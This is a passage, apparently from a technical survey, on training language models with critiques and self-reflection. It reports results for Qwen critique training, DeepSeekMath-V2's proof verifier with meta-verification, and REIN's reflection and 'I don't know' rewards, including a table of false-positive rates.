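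The content of the critique did matter. With the full method, the average was 44.6% when the critique said only that the solution was incorrect, 45.3% when it included the right answer, and 47.1% when it went step by step. The difference was much larger on the hardest training problems. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. Step-by-step critiques led to at least one successful revision on 55% of these, compared with 7% for either kind of short message. It is odd that giving the model the right answer helped no more than saying it was wrong. Still, the result suggests that a detailed critique partly teaches the model how to solve the problem, which is a confound in all training on a stronger model's critiques.

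In one experiment, Qwen3-8B acted as its own critic during training. It reached 68.1%, almost the same as with GPT-4o's critiques and 4.4 points above the weaker of the two controls. A stronger teacher is therefore less important to the method than the earlier results imply. The experiment also shows that self-critique can be useful during training, where a program or a reward model can sort good revisions from bad ones. A user who has only the model's own verdict can't check revisions this way.

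### Training judgement and solving together

Most of these methods rely on problems with a short final answer. Mathematical proofs don't have one, so a program can't label them by comparing answers. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a verifier, a model that finds faults in proofs, and used it to train a proof writer. The writer gets a higher reward if it finds and fixes problems in its own proof before submitting it. As the writer improves, its proofs become harder to judge, so DeepSeek uses more computation to check them and produce new labels for the verifier. A further check, called meta-verification, tests whether the faults listed in a critique are real, which reduces the number of invented ones.

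This addresses two weaknesses of Critic-CoT's rule, which needs a final answer and can reward a critique for a false objection. DeepSeek reports strong results in competition mathematics. But proof writing and proof judging improve in alternation, and each helps produce the other's training signal, so we can't tell from the final model's results how much of its skill at writing proofs came from learning to judge them. Testing that would require training the same proof writer with an equally good outside verifier and no reward for examining its own work.

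*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on simpler problems. Its models write out their reasoning, then a short reflection on whether the draft answer is reliable, then a final answer or "I don't know". All the versions of Qwen2.5-7B began with the same training in this format, and all were rewarded for correct final answers on GSM8K. Some were also rewarded when the reflection judged the draft correctly, or for answering "I don't know" on problems that none of 16 attempts had solved.

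The table shows the FPR (here, the share of wrong drafts that the reflection endorsed) and the share of all GSM8K questions that the model answered correctly.

| Rewards | FPR (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 28.0 | 84.6 |
| Plus accurate reflection | 19.0 | 85.2 |
| Plus admitting ignorance | 20.0 | 84.3 |
| Plus both | 11.0 | 85.0 |

The reward for accurate reflection cut the FPR by a third and raised accuracy by 0.6 points, or about eight questions. Huang, Yu and colleagues also report that the model's verdicts agreed more closely with the truth overall, which suggests that the FPR didn't fall simply because the model objected more often. On this test, at least, teaching a model to judge its drafts better hardly affected how many problems it got right. The reward for right answers already used the same answer key, so a reward for right verdicts may have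 added little new information.

More reflection made the results worse. When Huang, Yu and colleagues trained the model to go through two or three nested rounds of reflection and correction, the FPR fell from 11% to 8% and then 6%, but the share of questions it answered correctly also fell, from 85.0% to 80.4% and then 77.9%. This was partly because the model said more often that it didn't know the answer, but accuracy also fell on the questions it did answer, from 90.6% to 88.1%. They attribute the decline to overcorrection, meaning that the model rejected its own drafts too readily and abandoned good ones.
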